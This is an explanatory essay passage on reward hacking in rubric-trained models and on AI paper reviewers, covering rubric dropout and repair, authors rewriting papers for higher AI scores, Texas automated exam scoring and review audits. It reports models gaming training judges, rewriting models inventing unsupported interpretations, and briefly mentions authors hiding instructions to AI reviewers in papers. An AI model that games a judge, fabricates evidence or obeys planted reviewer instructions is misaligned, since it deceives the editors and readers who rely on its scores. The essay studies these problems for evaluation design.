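| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
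| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout seems to help in science, particularly with the largest model. The gains in medicine may be due to chance. The largest, 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, disappeared when the researchers repeated that run and got 23.1%. Nearly all the other figures come from a single run. Dropping 60% of the criteria, which they tried only with the largest medical model, did slightly worse than dropping none. Claude is also the only reference, so any error it makes that grows as the answers change could distort the comparison.

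A variant groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time, and any remaining copy keeps rewarding the trick. Dropping the copies together removes the requirement 50% of the time. The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, with the largest again from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but the earlier pair of runs shows a loss of 1.1 points.

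Dropout also only slows the decline. With 50% dropout, the largest science model still fell 16 points from its peak and ended at about 53%. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak, around step 200, would have given a score of about 67%.

A developer needs a signal other than the training judge's score to know when to stop training. The May study proposes one that needs no panel: the model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. A shrinking gap between the two likelihoods suggests that the model has learned the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

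### Repairing the rubric before training

Early stopping and dropout don't add criteria that are missing from a rubric. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

One system has a language model write an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric despite a serious fault. If a second check confirms the fault, the system revises the rubric and accepts the revision only if it lowers the faulty answer's score and keeps the valid criteria. It repeats this for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing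 method. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

The method is a sensible response to incomplete rubrics, but the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the faults and made the repairs, so a fault it does not detect could survive every round.

### Gains that experts recognised

The reward-hacking studies from May, June and August used models to compare answers from before and after training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had people make this comparison in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B judged the plans against these rubrics.

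Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the trained and original models' plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original's. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original's twice. This is good evidence that training on rubric scores can produce improvements that people value, although nobody carried out the plans.

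Goel and colleagues took several precautions against reward hacking. They required the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, and they penalized any plan over 750 words. They also used the model from training step 100, because after about step 120 the judge's score kept rising but began to diverge from that of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.

Even so, the plans did not improve in every way. The experts preferred the trained model's plans for soundness in 73% of comparisons, but for clarity in only 44% and feasibility in 36%. The judge's instructions included checking that plans used money and effort efficiently. Plans improved on this during training according to the judge but got worse according to Claude, so an inaccurate judge seems a likelier cause than an incomplete rubric.

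The study also shows that models are an uncertain substitute for such experts. A panel of three leading models from 2025 compared the same plans under the same guidelines, and the kappa between its majority preference and the experts' was only 0.30. Goel and colleagues consider such a panel useful for comparing models over many plans but noisy on individual plans.

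## Authors revising their work for the reviewer

Authors can revise their work the way training adjusts a model, by keeping the changes that raise the score. Suppose the dental report's author can revise it before the editor decides, and can run the automated reviewer on it as often as they like.

### What the score rewards

The author can work on substance, such as adding a comparison group, or on presentation, such as smoother prose. Say that each unit of effort on substance adds 1 to the score and each unit on presentation adds 0.2. Presentation is also much cheaper, because rewording a paragraph takes less work than collecting data. With *s* for effort on substance and *p* for effort on presentation:

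score gained = *s* + 0.2*p*

cost = *s*²/2 + 0.1 × *p*²/2

The author does best by adding effort until the burden of a little more equals the gain from it. This happens at *s* = 1 for substance and when 0.1*p* = 0.2, so *p* = 2, for presentation. The score rises by 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 points, with 0.4 points (29%) coming from presentation.

That share depends on the assumptions:

| Situation | Effort on substance | Effort on presentation | Presentation's share of the gain |
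|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 2 | 29% |
| Presentation costs a fifth as much | 1 | 10 | 67% |
| The reviewer gives half as much credit for substance | 0.5 | 2 | 62% |
| The author can afford a total cost of only 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 29% |

Language models have made the second row more realistic because they can rewrite text at almost no cost. The third row describes a reviewer that often misses real faults and improvements. In the last row, the author spends effort on presentation that could have gone into substance. If presentation earned no credit, an author with the same total effort would put in a full unit of substance.

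Under this model, the 0.4 points aren't necessarily wasted, because the score is right if readers also gain 0.2 from each unit of presentation. The experiments on revision are therefore hard to interpret unless someone other than the reviewer judged the revised work.

### Sixty rewritten papers

Baumann and colleagues tested how much rewriting alone can change a review score. A language model rewrote 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions in a single pass, at a cost of about 25 cents each. Nobody ran a new experiment or checked the new text. AI reviewers scored the old and new versions, and the average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewer.

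The papers were a random sample, so chance variation in the scores is unlikely to explain an average gain. Average scores also rose when a Claude model reviewed papers that a GPT model had rewritten, although they tended to rise more with GPT reviewers.

It is less clear why the reviewers scored the rewritten papers higher. These papers contained more hedging words, such as "may", and more emphatic words, such as "robust", which suggests a change of style. But the instructions also asked for substantive improvements, and Baumann and colleagues describe most of the more substantive edits as invented material, including interpretations that the experiments did not support. The 0.45-point gain could therefore come from a combination of clearer writing, empty polish and false content. No person reviewed the rewritten papers, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

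Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of presentation. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model polished papers while keeping their content. The average AI score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes an experiment that held the scientific evidence fixed during repeated revision. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and some criticisms weakened or disappeared even though the limitations remained.

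The survey also describes a test by Dycke and Gurevych of whether automated reviewers respond to a paper's substance. They made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers, and in 391 of these the alteration broke a link between the evidence and a claim. The automated reviewers' scores for those 391 versions did not differ significantly from their scores for versions with harmless surface edits. If that result holds for current reviewers, even the third row of the table overrates them.

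Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid. Ordinary rewriting breaks no such rule.

### Ten rounds of edits

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, simulated an author who revises repeatedly, using 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for the main conferences on language technology. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited the papers for ten rounds. The researchers also had it score the unedited papers repeatedly to measure how much the scores vary without edits.

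| Edits allowed | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Based on Baumann and colleagues' instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic editing had a real but small effect. After cosmetic edits, 36% of papers rose, but 27% rose with no editing at all (first row), so it is fairer to compare rises with falls. Rises outnumbered falls by 14 percentage points after cosmetic edits, while falls outnumbered rises by 1 point without them. The effect was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected, of which 42% rose and 19% fell.

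The effect in the third row was not significant at the strict threshold that Hatzel and colleagues used, which seems to contradict Baumann and colleagues. But Hatzel and colleagues had removed the instructions most likely to change a paper's content, used a much smaller model as the editor than the ones that rewrote the 60 papers, and scored in half-point steps, which can hide small gains. Together, the two studies suggest that the size of the effect varies considerably with the models and the instructions.

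Allowing the editing model to invent evidence helped no more than limiting it to cosmetic edits. The model seldom invented any and mostly added detail about methods, so the result is a poor guide to what a determined fraudster could achieve.

Hatzel and colleagues had no human reviewers for the edited papers either. They did not test whether the gains held with a different reviewer, so part of the gain may reflect one model's tendency to rate its own edits highly.

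### Complaints that disappear

Li and colleagues checked whether an author is right to take it as progress when a complaint is missing from the next review. A model revised papers in response to AI reviews, and the average scores of human-written papers then rose by about 0.3 points with each of three reviewers. The researchers had chosen papers that scored below the acceptance threshold, so some of them would probably have scored higher on a second reading even without revision.

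Li and colleagues identified 230 complaints that appeared in the first reviews of 22 papers but not in the second. Of these, 56 asked for things that rewriting could not provide, such as a new baseline. Human annotators found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the other 174. So about a third of the 230 complaints disappeared because the paper had improved. Ordinary variation between reviews probably accounts for many of the rest, but the study had no unrevised papers for comparison.

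This check does show that some of the improvement was real. By contrast, *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, infers that authors used the feedback to improve their papers because resubmitted papers scored higher. The AI reviewers gave both the advice and the scores, so higher scores alone can't support that inference.

### What feedback does to real authors

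In those simulations, a program revised the papers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real authors, run in 2024 on 31,020 manuscripts from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. For about half of the manuscripts, the authors received an email with a link to AI feedback on their paper, and the other authors received nothing.

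Over the next month, authors who received feedback posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the other group. That is an increase of 12.55%, or about one extra revision per 200 papers. The figure includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger.

The increase was clearest among authors who may have fewer colleagues to ask. It was about 20% for papers whose contacted authors all worked outside English-dominant countries, and 19% for authors early in their careers. There was no detectable effect among authors in English-dominant countries.

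Random assignment makes this good evidence that the emails caused revisions, but not that the papers improved, because nobody measured the quality of the new versions. An exploratory analysis found that the group that received emails made slightly more substantive changes, with little difference in surface edits. The comparison group received no email, so a reminder about the paper might have been enough to prompt some of the revisions. These authors also had no AI score to improve, so the trial tested the effect of advice more than of incentives.

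Reviewers have received similar advice about their own writing. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 ICLR 2025 reviews that received AI feedback. According to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), most revisions added detail or clarified the text without fundamentally changing the review. One reviewer recalled a comment growing from about 200 words to 250. People seem to make the easiest changes first, as the effort model would predict.

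### Revising the experiments too

In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present a system that can change a paper's code, run new experiments and then revise the manuscript. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts assesses each version. They tried the system on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, for five rounds each.

The system's own reviewer scored the original papers at 5.37 on average and the best revision of each at 6.53, a gain of 1.16. A separate AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, recorded a gain of 0.65. The difference suggests that close to half of the first gain may have been specific to the reviewer that guided the revisions.

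Even the gain of 0.65 probably overstates the improvement, because it uses each paper's best-scoring version. If a reviewer's scores for an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest of five scores would average 0.47 points above the paper's mean score. But chance can't explain the whole gain, because scores also rose from round to round, and they rose much less when the system had the same tools but no feedback from the reviewer.

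No person compared the revised papers with the originals, and two AI reviewers may share the same preferences. The pattern of changes is more convincing, because the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 in the idea itself. A reviewer that rewarded any confident rewrite would probably have dropped more of its objections about novelty. Vats and colleagues checked the 14 remaining objections that cited earlier work and found that the cited papers existed and supported the objections.

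This kind of revision took about nine hours and $65 per paper, 260 times the price of one of Baumann and colleagues' rewrites. The score gains are not directly comparable because they came from different papers and reviewers, but rewording a paper is evidently a much cheaper way to gain half a point than running experiments.

### Reviews that repeat each other

The incentive also depends on how much reviewers' preferences differ. Suppose a change in style adds 0.6 points to one reviewer's score and nothing to the scores of two others. The average score rises by 0.2. If all three reviewers share the preference, it rises by 0.6, and the author has a much better reason to make the change.

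AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues converted reviews into numerical representations of their wording and content, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 when AI reviewers wrote them and 0.81 when people did. Reviews of different papers averaged 0.65 for GPT-5.1, 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for people.

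Those AI reviewers all had the same instructions, which exaggerates the effect. In the actual ICLR 2026 reviews, the similarity was 0.486 for those a detector classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest. The measure also mixes style with content, so two reviews could use similar language and still raise different problems.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, November 2026) measures the overlap between two reviews by counting the problems they share. A language model lists the criticisms in each review and matches those that concern the same problem. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%.

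| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems raised per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Reviewers wrote slightly more criticisms, but each paper's authors received fewer distinct ones. Most criticisms still appeared in only one review, so a third reviewer was still well worth having.

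Reviews that a detector flagged as AI text account for only part of the rise, because overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev calculates that if overlap had risen by that amount for every pair, the total rise would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, but the calculation doesn't prove a cause. Some of the rise among unflagged reviews may come from AI use that the detector missed. The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. Polishing alone raised overlap by only about half a point, so similar wording is not the main explanation.

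### Papers that grow alike

Revising for the same reviewer can make papers more alike too. When Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite papers, the average similarity between different papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or about 6.5%. They used only a few models and a few sets of instructions, so papers revised with many different tools would probably converge less.

Similar introductions might not matter much, and could even make papers easier to skim. The more serious risk is to work that whoever wrote the rubric did not foresee. Suppose another clinic's reminders fail, and its report uses interviews with patients who stayed away to explain why. The report has no comparison group because it isn't that kind of study, but the editor's rubric counts this as a fault. The easiest way for the author to score better is to make the report look more like a trial, or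 to write a different kind of report next time.

Li and colleagues found signs of this. Most of the human-written papers that still scored low after repeated revision were about the failures, risks or limitations of AI systems. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, such papers averaged 5.00 before revision and 4.75 after five revisions. Human reviewers had given them average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several.

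Papers that still scored low after every revision are a selected group, so a second comparison is better evidence. Li and colleagues paired papers about limitations with papers that proposed a new method and had the same human score. Three AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. If authors learn that AI reviewers give such papers lower scores, they may write fewer of them, and studies of submitted papers would not detect the ones that were never written.

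Critics of automated essay scoring similarly feared that pupils would learn to write by formula. Their evidence mostly showed what the software would reward, such as scattering "however" through an essay, but didn't establish whether pupils' writing became more formulaic. Testing that would require comparing the writing of similar pupils with and without automated scoring. Teachers can also teach to a human marker's rubric, so the comparison would need to separate the software's effect from that of the test itself.

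For research papers, Baumann and colleagues measured the convergence directly, but only in a simulation. Gusev's figures come from real conferences but cover reviews, not papers.

### Revising is what review is for

Much of this may seem unfair to authors. If a reviewer says that "available on request" does not describe a method, and the author responds by printing the reminder texts, both the score and the report improve. An editor who publishes sound criteria should want authors to meet them. Clear writing also helps readers, and the reviewer may be the only source of quick advice for authors without well-connected colleagues.

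*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view, because people judged the results. The system revises a paper's text to score well on a rubric that predicts citations, and is instructed to leave the scientific content unchanged. Readers who had a relevant PhD or were working towards one compared 364 pairs of original and revised papers, without knowing which was which. Three readers judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revised version in 287 pairs (79%).

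So text written to score well with an automated reviewer can please people as well. In the effort model, presentation has some real value. The result doesn't show that this value is as high as the score implies, since people may also overrate polished prose. It also doesn't show that the revised papers were as accurate as the originals. A reader comparing two versions could easily miss a claim that had become slightly too strong, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that the system made no such changes.

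### Telling improvement from score-seeking

The survey of the arms race counts a revision as an improvement if it makes the work better or easier to assess, and as manipulation if it shifts the reviewer's judgment while the evidence supports no more than it did before. The author's motive is not a reliable way to distinguish the two, because an honest author who follows the reviewer's advice and a cynical one who only wants to be accepted may end up with the same text.

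With separate criteria, the editor can apply this distinction to each verdict. A better-organised methods section may rightly change the verdict on whether a reader could repeat the study, but it should change the verdict on whether the report compares similar patients only if the reviewer had missed that comparison earlier.

The editor can compare three changes in the average score for a batch of reports. Suppose the automated reviewer's average rises from 0.50 to 0.70 after authors revise. When the reviewer scores the unrevised reports again, their average moves from 0.50 to 0.52. Researchers then score both versions in random order, without seeing the reviewer's comments, and their average is 0.48 for the unrevised reports and 0.56 for the revised ones.

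gain according to the automated reviewer: 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18

gain according to the researchers: 0.08

The researchers did not recognise the remaining 0.10 of the gain. It may still be real, since an author could have corrected a sum that none of them had checked. The editor should compare the passages behind each verdict that changed. If a verdict on the evidence went from "not met" to "met" and only the adjectives are different, the author has raised the score without improving the report.

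## Deciding how much authority to give the reviewer

An editor who finds that only some gains are real can still use the automated reviewer where its mistakes do little damage. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, sensibly recommends stronger evidence when the stakes are higher and when AI has more influence on the result. For five possible jobs, this rule suggests roughly these requirements.

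| Job | Evidence of agreement | Evidence on score-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice to authors | Experts find most of a sample of comments correct | Little, if the editor decides by other means |
| Advice to human reviewers | The same, and reviewers reject the advice that is wrong | Reviewers do not go easier on papers polished for the model |
| Checks of verifiable faults | Sensitivity and specificity for each fault, measured against facts that somebody looked up | The reviewer still finds planted faults when they are disguised |
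| One opinion among several | Agreement with each person close to human–human agreement, on every criterion | People also see the improvement in revised work |
| Sole decision | The same for every kind of work, especially near the pass mark, with counts of wrong passes and wrong fails | The same, retested as authors adapt |

### From advice to decisions

Private advice to authors needs the least evidence that the reviewer is reliable, because an author can ignore a bad comment. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, offered eligible authors AI feedback on one paper each before they submitted in 2026. Such advice becomes riskier if the same reviewer later helps decide which papers to accept, because authors have had a chance to tailor their papers to it.

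There is some good evidence for using AI to advise human reviewers. According to a survey of such tools by the Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research, reviewers in the ICLR 2025 trial adopted more than 12,000 AI suggestions about their drafts, and people who compared the reviews blind preferred the updated version 89% of the time. The suggestions concerned things a reviewer could check, such as a vague comment or a complaint that the paper already answered. An editor could test whether reviewers also accept wrong suggestions by planting a few and counting how many they adopt.

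Publishers already check for verifiable faults on a large scale. In 2025, Springer Nature ran one tool on nearly half a million manuscripts to look for items such as ethics declarations and clinical-trial registrations. That figure doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. Many tools can confirm that a cited source exists, but reliable tools for checking whether the source supports the claim are only starting to appear. An author could pass a check for invented sources by replacing them with real but irrelevant ones.

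How a flag is used matters as much as the check itself, because it can serve only as advice to an editor or automatically reject the paper.

When the automated reviewer is one opinion among several, it should make different mistakes from the others. Two AI reviews overlap too much to count as two votes. Leaving scores and recommendations out of an AI review, as AAAI-26 did, limits its influence. The medical journal *NEJM AI* used two models as extra reviewers, but only on clinical trials that several editors already expected to accept. The models found some statistical problems that human reviewers had missed.

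Several older models are too lenient to be given sole authority over decisions. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-technology conference, using the conference's own guidelines. Four models accepted nearly all the papers. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two-thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. The models had no target acceptance rate, so an editor could partly correct for their leniency by accepting only the highest-scoring quarter. That would work only if the papers that most deserved acceptance scored highest, which can't be determined from acceptance rates.

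### How Texas divides the work

In Texas, a computer alone decides most scores for written answers in the state's school tests, known as STAAR. The scoring engine is not a language model applying a rubric. It learns from answers that people have scored, using features of grammar, sentence structure and meaning. Its agreement figures therefore say little about judge models, but an editor could copy the way it passes doubtful cases to people. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, describes the process:

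1. The engine scores every answer. It gives zero to answers that are blank, too short, mostly copied or mostly in Spanish, and no person reads these.
2. About 10% of the other answers go to human scorers at random.
3. Unusual answers go to expert scorers, for example when most of the words are unfamiliar to the engine.
4. A statistical model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a person's. Answers in the lowest tenth also go to people.
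5. The scorers don't see the engine's score, and theirs is final.
6. The developers retrain the engine on part of that season's random sample and rescore everything. Any newly doubtful answers go to people too.

People scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers in spring 2024. The table shows average exact agreement on the 16 short-answer questions, with weighted kappa in brackets.

| Short answers | Two people | Engine and final human score |
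|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% (0.82) | 87.1% (0.86) |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% (0.69) | 72.5% (0.61) |

The low-confidence filter works, because the engine differed from people on 27.5% of the answers the filter selected and on only 12.9% of the random sample. If about a sixth of the random sample would also have counted as low-confidence, as in the tests overall, the engine scored about one in ten of the remaining answers differently from a person. Not all of these differences are errors by the engine, since people also differ from each other.

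The comparison slightly favours the engine. When two people disagreed on a short answer, an expert settled the final score, so the final score is a less noisy target than one person's score. The developers had also trained the engine on about a quarter of the random sample. Agreement was just as high on answers kept out of training (87.8%), but two people had agreed on most of those answers.

A more serious gap is that the random check doesn't cover essays that automatically received a zero, about 10% of the total. Most of these essays had fewer than nine words or copied at least 80% of their text. The rules for assigning these zeros are probably right in most cases, but the check can't show how often they are wrong.

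The agency also checked agreement separately by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether pupils were still learning English. Only one question missed a threshold, and only for boys and English learners. An editor could likewise check agreement separately for reports from small clinics or from authors writing in a second language.

### What the Texas appeals show

Parents and school districts in Texas can ask for a person to rescore a test. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests on reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about 21% of those it reviewed.

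That 21% is not the engine's error rate. An appeal costs $50 unless the score rises, so districts mostly send tests whose scores look too low. The state never lowers a score on appeal, so even random differences between scorers would produce only increases. People had also given 42% of the scores that the state later raised, although they score only about a quarter of all answers. They receive the harder cases, so this doesn't show that they are less accurate than the engine.

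A Texas court made a similar point in 2025 when it ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. The judge wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right (*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, The Dallas Morning News, 2025).

Appeals can still show which of the engine's scores to check. Of the 5,420 tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring that year, 35% received a higher score, but among the roughly 450 third-grade tests the share was 85%. Rescoring a random sample of third-grade answers could show whether the engine was too strict or the district had chosen well which tests to submit. The fee also limits who benefits from appeals. One Dallas principal doubted that parents at a school with many low-income families would risk $50.

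The agency's main argument for the engine is cost. It estimates that using only people would require four to five times as many scorers and an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. If the engine's scores stop matching human scores closely enough, the agency says it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews, an education researcher, told The Austin Chronicle that the danger with such systems is that "people stop checking."

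### Why Ofqual says no

Texas often lets an engine alone set a pupil's mark. This would break Ofqual's rules, which require human judgment in marking. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It cites possible bias and inaccuracy, and the difficulty of explaining a mark to a student who wants to challenge it.

Better agreement would help with the first two concerns but not with the third. A student who asks why an essay lost four marks needs the actual reason, and a model's explanation may be a rationalisation. Human markers can rationalise too, but an exam board can question them and hold them responsible.

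Ofqual is more positive about using AI to check human marking. If a model's mark differs sharply from the examiner's, a second examiner can read the script. A false alarm then leads to one extra reading, but a mistake that the model and the examiner share would go unnoticed.

Williamson also warns that examiners who mark less could lose expertise. That would eventually weaken the human scores used to check the AI. The risk is plausible in Texas, which hired roughly 15,000 scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

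### Rules for human reviewers

Conferences also have to decide how to handle reviewers who consult language models on their own. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that researchers disagreed about whether this was an opportunity or a grave danger, so ICML adopted two policies, neither of which lets a model judge the paper. Policy A bans any use of language models in reviewing. Under Policy B, reviewers may use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but may not ask a model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, key points or an outline of the review.

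Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken the rules they had agreed to. ICML used watermarked PDFs to catch violations of the ban, which shows that it can be partly enforced, although Baumann and colleagues call such a policy impossible to enforce. Nobody knows how many reviewers escaped detection, and Policy B is harder to police because reviewers can ask a permitted question and a forbidden one in the same private conversation.

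Editors at the Alignment journal would first receive AI flags for problems they can check themselves. If the flags prove accurate, the system could later return flagged papers to their authors automatically. The authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any valid problems.

The journal may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper for about $30, but reviewers would see it only after submitting their own. The delay could waste some time if the AI report raises a point the reviewer would have wanted to pursue, but it keeps the reviewer's first opinion independent. An editor who copies this arrangement also gets a steady supply of independent human judgments to compare with the AI's, at no extra cost.

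### Three positions on AI reviews

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. They set two minimum conditions for AI reviews, which are that the reviews preserve the diversity of expert opinion and that authors can't easily raise their scores without improving the science. Even if a system met both, it would still be unclear who is accountable for a bad review. They also cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

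King and Worthington, whose AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts, think that with AI reviewing journals could publish faster, improve quality and make reviewing less adversarial, though they warn of "concerning downsides". They cite earlier research that raises concerns about leniency, manipulation, confidentiality and unclear responsibility for errors. They did not measure the collective effects of a switch to AI reviewing.

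These positions conflict less than they seem to. King and Worthington compared individual reviews, while Baumann and colleagues were concerned with the effect of similar models reviewing thousands of papers. AI reviews can each be better than the human reviews they replace and still leave a conference with a narrower range of criticism. Both findings are compatible with adding one AI review to the human ones, but the concern about diversity is a good reason not to replace all the human reviews.

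Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, ties the reviewer's authority to what it checks. Integrity filtering looks for basic signs that a paper is what it claims to be, such as real citations and results that its own code reproduces. Epistemic filtering judges which research is more valuable, using signs such as preregistration (declaring the analysis in advance) or results that survive many changes to the analysis. Hullman considers current AI well suited to integrity filtering. A result can survive many analyses that all share the same flaw, so epistemic filtering needs assumptions that developers rarely state.

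Hullman also rejects the search for a reviewer that nobody can game, because authors will shift effort towards any signal that affects decisions and away from things it doesn't measure, such as better theory. A related blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), extends this argument to tools that only tell human reviewers which checks a paper passed. On this view, even the second job in the table can change what authors write.

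Hullman is right that no reviewer can be completely immune to manipulation, but Baumann and colleagues ask only that manipulation not be trivially easy. An editor can act on both points by making it harder for authors to benefit from empty revisions and by watching what authors stop doing. Hullman proposes that developers say what each signal measures, what it is supposed to show, how it affects the decision and how authors may respond. For the dental reports, the editor would have to explain why a missing comparison group counts against an interview study.

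The editor could reasonably let the automated reviewer flag invented sources now, with a person confirming each one, and let it comment on the evidence as one opinion among several. The reviewer should not decide alone whether a report is important.

### Keeping the evidence current

An agreement figure describes one model, one rubric and one period's reports. Whatever job the editor chooses, the following routine would show when the figure no longer holds:

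1. Every quarter, people judge a fresh random sample without seeing the automated verdicts. The sample includes passes, fails and any automatic rejections.
2. After any change to the model, rubric or instructions, the editor repeats the bias tests and compares old and new verdicts on the same reports. The editor should also fix the model version, so that a supplier's update can't change it unnoticed.
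3. A separate reviewer from another model family scores revised reports, and authors never see its scores. People read a sample in which the first reviewer's score rose much more than the second's.
4. Authors can appeal free of charge to a person who hasn't seen the automated verdict.
5. The editor publishes the rubric, the model version and the agreement on each criterion, along with human–human agreement and the number of successful appeals.

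Appeals can't replace the audit, because nobody appeals against a wrong pass.

The size of the audit depends on what the editor wants to learn. If the automated reviewer is wrong about the main claim in roughly 10% of reports, the number needed to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 reports

A second person could read a quarter of them, as Texas does for short answers, to keep the figure for agreement between human reviewers up to date. This would add 35 readings, bringing the total to 174, which would take 58 hours at 20 minutes each.

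| Aim | Reports to audit |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 10% error rate to within 5 points | 139 |
| Estimate it to within 3 points | 385 |
| Be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed reports hide an invented source, if the audit finds none | 299 passed reports |

These numbers hardly depend on how many reports the editor receives, unless the audit covers a large part of them. A fixed share such as Texas's 10% is therefore a poor guide for a small journal. It gives Texas tens of thousands of answers per question, but would give an editor with 1,000 reports only 100.

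Even an audit of 139 reports can miss a serious decline. If the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% between two audits of that size, the difference would be statistically significant only about two-thirds of the time. An editor who sees a suspicious rise in errors should enlarge the sample before dismissing it as chance, and have people confirm the automated reviewer's verdicts in the meantime.

Publishing the rubric helps authors who want to game it, but authors also need it to write a better report or make a reasoned appeal. The editor can publish the criteria and the agreement figures while keeping the planted errors and the second reviewer's instructions private.
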